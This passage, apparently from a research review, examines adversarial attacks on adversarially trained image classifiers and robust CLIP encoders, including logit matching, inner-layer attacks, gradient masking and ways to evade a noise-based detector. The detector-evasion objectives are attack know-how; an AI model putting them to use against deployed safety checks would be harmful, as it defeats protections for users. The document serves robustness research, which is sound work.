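||R(x) − R(x_t)|| / ||R(x_t)|| + λ · Q(x)

The first part rewards matching the target's features. The second, called a regulariser, rewards another property Q of the picture, with a weight λ unrelated to the λ in the variance formula. They ran a plain search, an adversarial one that favours pictures unlike the target, and one with a regulariser that favours smooth, natural-looking pictures. The table gives the share of results that LPIPS rated closer to the target than to the starting noise.

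| Dataset | Network | No regulariser | Natural-looking | Unlike the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, robust | 63.25% | 79.00% | 0.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, robust | 0.25% | 41.41% | 1.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, standard | 0.00% | 21.09% | 1.33% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, robust | 42.00% | 46.75% | 0.33% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, standard | 0.00% | 17.00% | 0.00% |

A regulariser that favours natural-looking pictures can make even a standard network seem to have somewhat human-like features. With the adversarial regulariser, no robust or standard network scored above 14%. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a regulariser, and most robust networks still do much better than standard ones in that comparison.

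The adversarial results show that pictures with similar robust features can look different. They are much weaker evidence against the networks' resistance to small perturbations, because the searches did not limit the size of the perturbation.

Resemblance depends on more than adversarial training. VGG-16 scored poorly on CIFAR-10 under three different robust training methods. Ordinary data augmentation, such as flipping pictures and shifting their colours, greatly improved the robust ResNet-18's score. Contrastive training teaches a network, without labels, to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture. It produced some of the best results when those copies included adversarial ones.

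### Confident regions that reach other classes

A matching attack keeps the picture nearly fixed and changes the network's output. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) did the reverse in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*. They started from a picture of one class, such as a goose, and moved it towards a picture of another, such as a terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in the goose class high.

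At each step, the algorithm takes the direction from the current picture to the terrier and removes the part along the gradient of the loss for "goose". The remaining direction is at right angles to the gradient, so moving along it leaves the loss roughly unchanged. A small correction then raises the confidence in "goose" again. On ImageNet, the search ran for up to 400 steps and stopped early if the confidence fell more than 0.2 below that of the original picture.

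They tried this with about 1,000 source pictures and five targets for each, on standard and adversarially trained networks. The final pictures looked much more like their targets than their sources, but the networks still confidently gave them the sources' labels. The table shows how far the final pictures were from their targets, with colour values from 0 to 1. DeiT-S is a transformer.

| Network | Largest change to one colour value | Root-mean-square change | LPIPS distance |
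|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.746 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.116 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.821 | 0.046 | 0.219 |

For the standard ResNet-50, the largest change is about 12/255, so the final picture is close to an ordinary adversarial example, a slightly perturbed terrier that the network labels "goose". The robust networks were trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. The final picture for the robust ResNet-50 differs from the terrier by up to 0.746, almost 48 times that budget. These pictures therefore don't show that the network fails within its training budget.

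These results still challenge the idea that only visible changes can alter what a robust network relies on. The root-mean-square change for the robust ResNet-50 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 11, and the low LPIPS distance suggests that the pictures look much like their targets. Balasubramanian and colleagues could sometimes see traces of the source but usually found the differences hard to notice. So a change that people barely see can make this network classify a terrier as a goose, if it can alter some colour values by far more than the limit used in training. The robust DeiT-S did better, and traces of the source were visible in its final pictures.

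The confident regions were also wide. On a straight line from the source to the final picture, confidence in the source's class averaged 0.96 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.93 for the robust one. Inside triangles formed by the source and two final pictures, it averaged 0.56 for the standard network and 0.83 for the robust one. By the triangle measure, adversarial training made the ResNet-50 less sensitive to large changes, but the robust DeiT-S averaged 0.59, lower than the standard one's 0.68.

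The algorithm keeps only one class's probability roughly constant. The other logits can change a lot, so the final image may not have the source's logits, let alone its features.

### Why many distant inputs can share an output

A network can confidently classify pictures of terriers as geese and still resist logit matching. Whether matching succeeds depends on how close the source picture is to one that produces the target logits, and there can be an enormous number of such pictures without any being close to a particular source.

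A CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 numbers into 10 logits, so the images that share a given logit vector usually form a set with at least 3,062 dimensions. In the two-feature example, the robust score is just x₁, so every input on the infinite line x₁ = −1 matches the target, but every point on that line is at least 2 away from the source (1, 0.1). Adversarial training can even enlarge such sets, because a classifier that ignores x₂ can give the same output to inputs with very different values of x₂.

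Size still matters on average. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that adversarial examples exist because the set of pictures a network confidently assigns to a class fills almost the whole space of possible pictures. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

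(D − d)/6 + a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size

In a space with as many dimensions as CIFAR-10's, this falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid that spans only a few dimensions to about 50 for one that spans all the dimensions of the space.

To study real networks, they started from random noise and changed it until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They estimated that the resulting pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and in about 250 for the most robust of the 18 networks they tested. Real pictures of a single class varied in about 10. The search also had to move further from the noise on networks whose pictures varied in fewer dimensions, as we would expect if robust networks are harder to attack.

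The pictures fit the human prior less well. On a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, they were unrecognisable for all ten classes. On one with 71.07%, people could recognise the horse, the dog and the deer, which were the classes with the fewest dimensions, but most of the others still looked like noise. A network can therefore be quite robust and still confidently classify pictures that people can't recognise.

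This test requires unusually high confidence. When robust networks classify a real picture correctly, they typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70%, so the logits of a picture that reaches 90% would usually be a poor match for those of a real picture. A search that copied a real picture's logits might find pictures of a different kind.

### How people see attacked pictures

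If robust networks rely on patterns that people can see, attacks that fool these networks should often fool people too. Perturbations made on other networks can also affect people, but the effect appears weaker. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that perturbations made with convolutional networks pushed viewers' answers towards the attacker's chosen class when viewers had little time to look.

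*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) compared perturbations from a standard network with those from networks trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Perturbations from the network trained at 3 strongly disrupted the categories people reported, at sizes well above the training budget but well below the typical distance between two natural pictures. Engstrom's robust network, also trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, resisted feature matching beyond that budget too, so the result supports the idea that visible features help protect such networks against perturbations larger than the training budget.

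Within the usual perturbation budget, the evidence is more mixed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 classified the attacked images. The researchers averaged about 64% correct and GPT-4 scored 44%. The researchers then did considerably better on the unattacked originals.

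Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if two of the four raters named the original class, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures, or 28%, were invalid. For 39% of those, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. The rest showed no clear object of the original class.

For only about 11% of the network's errors, most of the human raters thought the attacked picture looked like the class the network chose. In 72%, the original class was still recognisable by the study's fairly generous standard. The study was small, the raters were not independent, and the network had misclassified some of the pictures even before the attack. Even so, the results suggest that this highly robust network still relied partly on patterns that a small perturbation could imitate without persuading people that the picture showed the new class.

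The 11% amounts to about 280 of the 10,000 test pictures. For these, the usual perturbation budget was large enough to make a picture look like another class to both people and the network. A classifier that labelled pictures as people do would also change its label on these, so some successful matches at 8/255 may not reflect a flaw in the network.

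## Do matching attacks still work on robust classifiers, and are they the strongest attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues made their prediction in 2020 but did not test it. Six years later, there seems to be no published experiment that runs logit matching against an adversarially trained classifier and reports how close the logits came to the target's. The evidence comes from related experiments, which match features or embeddings on robust networks, or match logits on standard ones. These experiments define success differently, so the same attack can count as a success in one paper and a failure in another.

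### Three ways to count a success

An experimenter can check whether the label changed, measure the residual, or calculate what share of the original distance the attack covered, and these measures can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose a cat picture has logits (7, 3, 0) for cat, dog and truck, and the attacker tries to match the logits of a real dog picture, (2, 6, −6). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the perturbation budget lets the attacker change the three logits by 5 in total.

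| Attack | Logits reached | Label | Residual | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 3, 0) | cat | 8.37 | 0% |
| Best possible match | (5, 3, −3) | cat | 5.20 | 38% |
| Lowering "cat" only | (2, 3, 0) | dog | 6.71 | 20% |

The matching attacker uses 3 of the 5 units on the truck logit, which doesn't affect whether the cat or dog logit is larger, so the label stays "cat". The attacker who targets only the label changes it to "dog" but matches the target's logits less closely. Real networks have no such simple limit on their logits, but the same conflict can arise whenever the source and target differ in logits that don't decide the label.

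### The few tests on robust networks

Engstrom and colleagues ran the feature-matching experiment that is still the closest to a direct test, and PGD found no close match within the ℓ2 training radius of 3. They reported the remaining distance between the features, but not how often the label changed. Springer and colleagues also matched features on robust networks, but they reported the similarity only for the other networks they tested the images on.

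*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) also used separate networks. It ran PGD on the features of two reference networks, one standard and one robust, and tested the resulting images on other classifiers. Against a standard classifier, attacks built on standard features succeeded often, and attacks built on robust features succeeded much less often. Both kinds had low success rates against an adversarially trained classifier. But a low rate here could mean either that the robust classifier resists such attacks or only that the perturbations didn't transfer from the reference network.

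Logit matching has probably been tried on more robust classifiers than the literature shows. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) wrote a program that assembles an attack from ready-made parts to suit each defence. The program can choose logit matching as the loss, with the target image drawn at random. Across 24 defences, its attacks outperformed AutoAttack. The comparison was between whole attacks, so we can't tell how much logit matching contributed, or whether it contributed anything on the adversarially trained networks.

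### Logit matching can fail on a standard network

Logit matching can fail even on classifiers that aren't robust. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, ran it on three standard networks while testing their own detector. They used 100 steps of BIM, which is PGD without the random start, under ℓ∞ budgets. The table compares the networks' accuracy under this attack with their accuracy when BIM instead increases the cross-entropy loss on the true label.

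| Network | Loss | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | cross-entropy | 33.5% | 6.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | logit matching | 80.6% | 63.2% | 46.3% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | cross-entropy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | logit matching | 46.1% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | cross-entropy | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
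| Swin transformer, ImageNet | logit matching | 46.1% | 7.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, logit matching with a budget of 8/255 left the ResNet-18 with 46.3% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues changed every label with the same objective, dataset and budget, but they attacked a wide ResNet, and the two groups may also have chosen different step sizes and targets. The cross-entropy attack was also easier, since any wrong label counted as a success.

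Still, Mądry's adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD, almost exactly what this undefended ResNet-18 kept under logit matching. Someone who saw only the matching result could easily mistake the ResNet-18 for a robust classifier. If Tramèr's prediction came true in an experiment set up like this one, we would learn very little about adversarial training from the attack's failure.

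### Losses that act on the gap between two classes

The usual way to attack a robust classifier is to push on the difference between two logits. For a chosen wrong label t, the attacker can minimise

max_{j≠t} z_j(x') − z_t(x')

which falls below zero exactly when t wins. All progress on this loss is progress towards the label. The matching loss spreads the effort differently. Its gradient with respect to the logits is 2(z(x') − z(x_t)), so each logit counts in proportion to its own error, whether or not it affects the label.

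Tramèr and colleagues recommend losses that are consistent, meaning that a better value always corresponds to a stronger attack. The matching loss isn't consistent when the aim is to change the label. Suppose the attacker is trying to match the real dog from the earlier examples, with logits (2, 6, 1), and can reach either (4.1, 4, 1) or (3.5, 4, 3). The squared residuals are 8.41 and 10.25, so a perfect optimiser would return the first, which the classifier labels "cat", even though it labels the second "dog". The problem disappears only when the residual can fall below the target's logit gap divided by √2, which is often possible on a standard network but may not be on a robust one.

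Cross-entropy has its own weakness. When a network is very confident in the true label, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, and rounding can wipe out what is left. Croce and Hein designed the targeted loss in AutoAttack to avoid this:

−(z_y − z_t) / ( z_(1) − ½(z_(3) + z_(4)) )

The attacker maximises this ratio, where y is the true label and z_(k) is the k-th largest logit. Dividing by other logit differences cancels the logits' overall scale, so very large or very small logits alone can't weaken the attack.

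The gradient of the matching loss doesn't vanish while the logits are far from the target's, so a matching attack may make progress on an overconfident network where a cross-entropy attack stalls. However, most robust CIFAR-10 networks are underconfident, so matching has less advantage on them.

A multi-targeted attack repeats the search for every wrong class, which takes nine runs on CIFAR-10, and counts the classifier as fooled on an image if any run succeeds. A matching attack could likewise use target images from all nine wrong classes, and several from each, but every added target requires more computation.

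In principle, matching can't change labels more often than the best targeted attack. A targeted attack that always finds a solution when one exists would succeed on every picture where a match close enough to force the label is possible. Matching could do better in practice only if its loss were easier to optimise, and on Zhou and Patel's standard networks it clearly did no better than cross-entropy. An attacker has a better reason to match logits when something besides the label matters, such as when a detector checks the scores.

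### Which picture to copy

Tramèr and colleagues matched the logits of an arbitrary real picture from another class. The mimicry attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* matched a class's average logits instead, and it evaded a standard ResNet-56 more than 99% of the time with 50 steps at 8/255. An attacker could also look for the picture whose logits are already nearest to those of the image being attacked.

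In this invented example, the cat again has logits (7, 3, 0), and the attacker can choose from three real dogs. The fifth column gives the residual below which the label "dog" is certain, and the last column gives the share of the distance that the attacker must cover to reach that residual.

| Target | Logits | Distance from the cat | Logit gap | Certain below | Share to cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
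| Nearest dog | (4, 5, 0) | 3.61 | 1 | 0.71 | 80% |
| Middle dog | (2, 6, 1) | 5.92 | 4 | 2.83 | 52% |
| Furthest dog | (0, 10, −1) | 9.95 | 10 | 7.07 | 29% |
| Average of the three | (2, 7, 0) | 6.40 | 5 | 3.54 | 45% |

The nearest dog is the best target for a small residual, but the attacker has to match it almost perfectly before the label is certain. With the furthest dog, covering less than a third of the distance is enough. All four targets require the logits to move by a similar absolute distance, about 2.9 to 3.1, because the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is 4/√2, or 2.83, away from the cat whichever dog the attacker copies. The fraction of the distance covered therefore means little unless we know how the experimenter chose the targets.

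A class average has an advantage over a random member of the class because it is always at least as close to the source as the members are on average. The average squared distance from the source to the members equals the squared distance from the source to the class average, plus the average squared distance from the members to the class average. In the example, 49 = 41 + 8. However, there may be no picture with exactly the average logits.

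The choice of target probably matters more on a robust classifier. Seguin and colleagues found that the logit gaps of their robust CIFAR-10 network clustered near zero, so even a close match to a randomly drawn target may not ensure that the network assigns the target's label. Choosing targets with large gaps would make a close match more likely to force the label, but those targets may also be the hardest to match closely. None of these papers compares choices of target on a robust network.

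### Attacks through the inner layers

Adversarial training acts on the final loss, so attacks on the inner layers might still work. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that the inner layers of networks trained by Mądry's method are still highly vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. It also introduces Latent Attack, an ℓ∞ attack that does about as well as PGD on several datasets. A vulnerable inner layer doesn't by itself make the whole classifier vulnerable, because an attacker can change that layer's activations only by changing the pixels.

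*Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features* (2021) introduced LAFEAT, an attack that uses a network's inner layers without trying to match a target image. The attacker freezes the network, attaches a small extra classifier to an inner layer, and trains it to predict the class from that layer's activations. A gradient search then attacks a weighted mixture of the extra classifier's logits and the network's own, after dividing each set by the true class's current lead. Whenever the extra classifier is wrong, the search puts all the weight on the network's own logits. The best layer to attack was usually the second-to-last block.

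The paper compares LAFEAT with 100 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack on published CIFAR-10 defences, at a budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. The LAFEAT figures are for its longest run.

| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.26% | 60.04% | 59.94% |
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| Adversarial training (Engstrom and colleagues) | 52.32% | 49.21% | 49.09% |
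| Neural level sets | 79.83% | 40.22% | 39.77% |
| Feature scattering | 69.01% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
| Stylized adversarial defense | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
| Manifold regularization | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |

On the first three defences, LAFEAT lowered accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.14 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, although this version of LAFEAT may need 100,000 passes through the network per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack.

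Another experiment measures the effect of LAFEAT's use of inner layers separately from its other improvements. On a wide ResNet with ordinary adversarial training, 100 steps of PGD left 47.06% accuracy. LAFEAT left 41.21% without the inner layers and 41.05% with them. The inner layers therefore contributed only 0.16 points of the gain on this network, and the better loss and search contributed the rest. Averaged over 14 defences, some of them much weaker, the inner layers mattered more than any of LAFEAT's other changes. So they help most against defences with other problems, and there is little sign that they make a well-trained robust classifier much easier to attack.

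The defences in the table date from 2020 or earlier. The leading RobustBench model of spring 2026 keeps 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Known attacks therefore produce a wrong label on about 26% of the pictures, compared with about 40% for the best network in the table.

### When PGD fails for the wrong reason

In the last four rows of the table, accuracy was 69% to 80% under PGD but 1% to 40% under AutoAttack. PGD failed to find perturbations within the budget that caused wrong labels. This is gradient masking, in which a network looks more robust than it is because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack.

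The k-winners-take-all network, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2020, is designed to produce this effect. After each layer it keeps only the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. Tramèr and colleagues studied the version that keeps a tenth of the activations. A tiny change to the picture can alter which activations are kept, which makes the output jump. Between jumps the loss is almost flat, so the gradient describes the loss only in a small region around the current picture.

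Xiao and colleagues also combined the design with adversarial training. They claimed that the resulting ResNet-18 had 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 13.1% without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss rose and fell without improving reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

They then smoothed out the jumps by estimating the average slope of the loss at each of 100 steps from 20,000 copies of the picture, each with random noise of standard deviation 8/255. This attack used two million noisy copies per picture and reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

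Plain adversarial training would have kept accuracy above 40%, so adding k-winners-take-all made things much worse. Adversarial training depends on an attack that finds bad perturbations during training. If the attack can't find them, the network gets no useful examples to learn from, so an adversarially trained network isn't necessarily robust. Logit matching with ordinary PGD would probably have failed on this network too, because the attack's gradients pass through the same broken layers, and someone might have taken that failure as support for the prediction.

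### The usual checks

Researchers test for gradient masking by making the attack stronger. They can run more steps so that a slow search has time to finish, though 400 steps were not enough on the k-winners-take-all network, where the erratic loss was the more useful clue. They can also restart the attack from new random points, which can lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more, according to Tramèr and colleagues.

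Testing with larger budgets is another way to check an attack's strength, because any classifier must fail once the attacker can change the input enough. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey. The original attacks on the generative classifier described earlier still couldn't reduce its accuracy to zero at that budget, which showed that the attacks were inadequate.

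Some gradient-free attacks, including one in AutoAttack, query the network's scores, and others query only its labels. Attacks made on a substitute network also need no gradients from the target, but they are a weak test of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues note that the best of them typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

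The large-budget check is especially clear-cut for a matching attack. If the attacker may give every pixel any value, they can use the target picture itself, so the residual has to reach zero. The robust network of Engstrom and colleagues passed a milder form of this check in the feature-matching experiment.

### Is the model resisting, or is the optimiser failing?

Gradient comparisons give some reason to trust PGD more on ordinary adversarially trained networks than on standard ones. Zhou and Patel compared gradients at successive points near the same image. The gradients pointed in much more similar directions on ResNet-50s trained adversarially with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 than on a standard ResNet-50, so the robust networks were close to linear around the data.

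That would help a matching attack. If the logits were exactly linear within the budget, with Jacobian J, the objective would become

||Jδ − (z(x_t) − z(x))||²

This is a convex function of δ, and the permitted changes form a convex set, so the search couldn't get trapped in a local minimum worse than the best match. Convexity doesn't guarantee a fast search, however. If some combinations of logits respond far more strongly to the pixels than others, PGD may correct those quickly but need many steps to correct the rest. A single run of 100 steps at a fixed step size could then still leave an avoidable residual.

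The evidence about whether attacks can change labels is much firmer. On the network of Engstrom and colleagues, PGD left 52.32% of pictures correctly classified, AutoAttack 49.21% and the longest LAFEAT run 49.09%. These attacks use different losses and search methods, and one of AutoAttack's components uses no gradients. Since such different methods gave such similar results, the network itself is probably why the remaining labels don't change. If no attack can change those labels, none can closely match the logits of a clear example of another class either, because that would change the label. For the other half of the pictures, nobody has measured how closely an attack can match such logits.

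### Aiming at an embedding on robust CLIP encoders

The newest evidence comes from encoders rather than ordinary classifiers. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. It classifies a picture by picking the class name whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding.

Several methods make the image encoder robust. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* describes TeCoA as adversarial training with ImageNet labels, using the similarities as logits. FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels and trains the encoder to keep a perturbed picture's embedding close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean picture. FARE therefore directly penalises the kind of movement that an embedding-matching attack needs, while adversarial training of a classifier penalises it only indirectly.

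Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, attacked these two encoders, two other robust versions of CLIP (PMG and TRADES), standard CLIP, and SigLIP, a similar model with a different training objective. Their attack raises the picture's similarity to the text embedding of a chosen class while lowering its similarity to the true class. It runs for 20 steps with the Adam optimiser under an ℓ∞ budget. The table gives the average similarity to the target text after the attack, over 300 picture-target pairs per entry. The last column shows how often a ResNet-50 that was not used in the attack ranked the target among its five most likely classes.

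| Encoder | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | Target in ResNet-50's top five, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, standard | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP, standard | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 18.0% |
| TeCoA | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 26.7% |
| PMG | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 26.3% |
| TRADES | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 21.3% |

The robust encoders all ended with lower similarities than standard CLIP, but this isn't enough to show that they resisted the attack. SigLIP's similarities are just as low, and it had no adversarial training. Similarity scales differ between encoders, and the results don't include the values from before the attack, so we can't tell what share of the distance the attack covered on any encoder.

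Changes within one encoder are more informative. From the smallest budget to the largest, similarity rose by 0.06 for standard CLIP and by 0.11 to 0.15 for the robust versions. This attack, at least, had most of its effect on standard CLIP by 4/255, while its effect on the robust encoders continued to grow with the budget. However, the larger budgets far exceed those used in training. TeCoA was trained at 1/255 and FARE probably at 4/255, though Yang and Zhou could not confirm which version of FARE they had.

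The optimiser also limited the attack. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam can move a colour value by only about 0.2 in 20 steps, less than the 0.25 that a budget of 64/255 allows. When Yang and Zhou ran 100 steps of targeted PGD on a separate set of pictures, every similarity rose.

| Encoder | 16/255, Adam | 16/255, PGD | 64/255, Adam | 64/255, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, standard | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
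| FARE | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| TeCoA | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

At 64/255, PGD reached a higher similarity on FARE than the shorter attack had reached on standard CLIP. The robust encoders had therefore seemed resistant partly because the shorter attack was weak.

Aiming at a text embedding is also closer to an ordinary targeted attack than to logit matching, which copies a real picture's logits. This is because similarity to one class name is in effect a single logit, and raising it has no natural stopping point. Even the highest similarity in the table, 0.63, leaves a distance of 0.86 between two embeddings scaled to length 1.

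The ResNet-50 results fit the idea that robust networks respond to patterns that other networks also respond to. At 4/255, the ResNet-50 ranked the target in its top five for at most 1% of pictures from any encoder. At 64/255, the figure stayed near 2% for the standard encoders but rose to between 18% and 27% for the robust ones. Yang and Zhou also measured how much the target's score on the ResNet-50 rose compared with other classes. In the main experiments, the best result among the robust encoders was 5.24, for TeCoA. This was just below 5.37, the value they had set for an even mix of the source and a real picture of the target.

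But PGD's closer matches did not increase the ResNet-50's evidence for the target. For TeCoA at 64/255, the longer attack raised the similarity from 0.32 to 0.45, while the ResNet-50's evidence fell from 5.02 to 4.59. The extra similarity probably came from patterns peculiar to the TeCoA encoder, which suggests that even a robust encoder has some patterns of this kind that a determined attacker can use.

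## What happens when a detector is placed on top of a robust classifier?

An attacker has most reason to match logits when a detector checks them. Tramèr and colleagues therefore ended their account of the noise test by asking the reader how well the test works on a robust classifier. They also asked whether some attack on the two together would work better than logit matching, for example one that directly controls s2, the predicted class's lead over another class.

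Neither question seems to have a published answer. Roth and colleagues could have answered the first, because they used a released, adversarially trained version of their wide ResNet and adversarially trained two smaller networks themselves. But they never ran the noise test on these networks. The two later studies of the test, *Are Odds Really Odd?* and the one by Mahmood and colleagues, also used standard networks.

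The table compares the two defences on CIFAR-10, with the noise test's correction step included. Each cell gives accuracy on clean pictures, then on attacked ones.

| Network | Adversarial training, PGD | Noise test, PGD | Noise test, attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 87.3% / 55.2% | 96.0% / 92.7% | 91.7% / 56.0% |
| 7-layer network | 82.2% / 44.4% | 93.6% / 89.5% | 91.2% / 56.6% |
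| 4-layer network | 68.2% / 40.4% | 71.0% / 67.6% | 69.0% / 56.5% |

Against an attacker who knew about the noise, the wide ResNet with the noise test was barely more accurate than the adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues later cut the detection rate to zero. The 55.2% figure is also probably too high, since Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% on what appears to be the same network.

If the detector fails, a robust network would still label many attacked pictures correctly, whereas a standard network would label almost none correctly. Adding a detector to a robust network can lower accuracy only by rejecting pictures that the network would have labelled correctly.

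### What the noise test could measure on a robust classifier

Nobody has measured how much the noise test would add, so any estimate relies on reasoning. The test flags a picture when s1 + s2 is unusually large, where s1 is the negative of the average lead under noise.

On a standard network, the test catches ordinary PGD because the attack produces an abnormally large s2. A robust network's logits change slowly as the input is perturbed, so PGD may need most of its budget just to flip the label. The wrong label then has only a small lead, but so do many correct labels, because robust networks generally have small logit gaps.

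Noise should also change the lead less with a robust classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that training for adversarial robustness improves robustness to many kinds of random corruption. Robust networks are also closer to linear around real images, and an exactly linear network has no drift.

Small drifts alone wouldn't make the test useless, because it standardises each drift against those of real pictures. Shrinking every drift by the same factor therefore doesn't change the result. The invented numbers below are for a cat picture that PGD has made the classifier label "dog", where i is the class "cat".

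| Network | s2 | s1 | Sum | Real dogs: mean, standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14 | −8 | 6 | 0.2, 0.4 | 14.5 |
| Standard, logits divided by ten | 1.4 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.02, 0.04 | 14.5 |
| Robust | 0.5 | −0.42 | 0.08 | 0.02, 0.04 | 1.5 |

The test loses its signal only in the last row, where the attacked picture's drift has shrunk far more than the spread among real pictures. Adversarial training could plausibly cause this, since it removes the excess confidence that made PGD easy to detect. If so, an attacker could evade the test with ordinary PGD, so it would hardly matter that matching another class's logits had become harder.

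Stronger noise might restore some of the signal the test relies on. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, the original test caught 38.2% of confident targeted attacks on the standard network when the noise had a standard deviation of about one step on the 0 to 255 colour scale, and 96.6% when it was about 13 steps, both with a 1% false-alarm rate. A robust network may need still more noise before its output changes in a way that reveals an attack. But strong noise also disturbs real pictures, so only an experiment could show whether it would make the test better or worse.

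### An attack on the lead itself

The second question is about the attacker's objective. Logit matching on CIFAR-10 tries to reproduce ten numbers, which is more than evading the noise test requires. The test flags a picture only if the drift towards some class is too high, so the attacker needs a wrong label whose lead is ordinary and survives noise. One simple objective for a target class t is to minimise

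( z_t(x') − max_{j≠t} z_j(x') − m )²

where m is the typical lead of real pictures of class t. The attack raises the target's lead to m and then stops. Averaging the objective over noisy copies, with m taken from noisy real pictures, would deal with s1 too.

Unlike logit matching, this attack wouldn't use its budget on logits that don't affect the label. Small logit gaps would also help it, because a small lead looks normal on a robust network.

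An attack that controls the lead may also largely control the response to noise. Tramèr and colleagues point out that in logistic regression, a linear classifier, confidence depends on the distance to the class boundary, and that distance determines how likely Gaussian noise is to change the label. An attack that gives the picture an ordinary lead therefore also gives it ordinary resistance to noise. Robust networks are only roughly linear near real pictures, so the link should be weaker for them.

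### Other detectors on a robust network

The closest measurements are of detectors that use features. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fitted several of these detectors to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Most had been designed for standard networks, which mislabel almost every attacked image. A robust network still labels many attacked images correctly, so Pang and colleagues judged each detector by how well it separated wrong labels from right ones, rather than attacked images from clean ones.

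The AUC in the table is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen correctly labelled picture as more certain than a randomly chosen mislabelled one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives accuracy on the pictures that remain when the threshold is set to reject at most 5% of correctly labelled ones. The attack was 100 steps of PGD with ten restarts at 8/255, aimed only at the classifier.

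| Detector | AUC, clean | AUC, attacked | Accuracy on accepted pictures, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.618 | 0.588 | 53.12% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.712 | 0.660 | 54.92% |
| Gaussian discriminant analysis | 0.453 | 0.461 | 52.67% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.703 | 0.607 | 54.35% |
| Highest class probability | 0.857 | 0.768 | 57.30% |
| Rectified confidence | 0.861 | 0.776 | 58.21% |

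The first four detectors measure how typical a picture's features are, and they did slightly better or slightly worse than guessing, even though the attacker did not try to evade them. The network's highest probability worked much better as a detector. This agrees with the link Seguin and colleagues found between large logit gaps and resistance to attack on robust networks. None of these detectors measures drift under noise, so the table supports the reasoning about the noise test only indirectly.

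Pang and colleagues proposed a method called rectified confidence. It relies on the fact that when the network gives its predicted class a probability above one half, the true class's probability is above one half if the prediction is right and below one half if it is wrong. Knowing the true class's probability would therefore be enough to separate right from wrong predictions perfectly in such cases. Under a ten-step attack, rejecting pictures by the true class's probability raised accuracy from 53.58% to 88.75%, while rejecting them by the highest probability raised it only to 57.23%.

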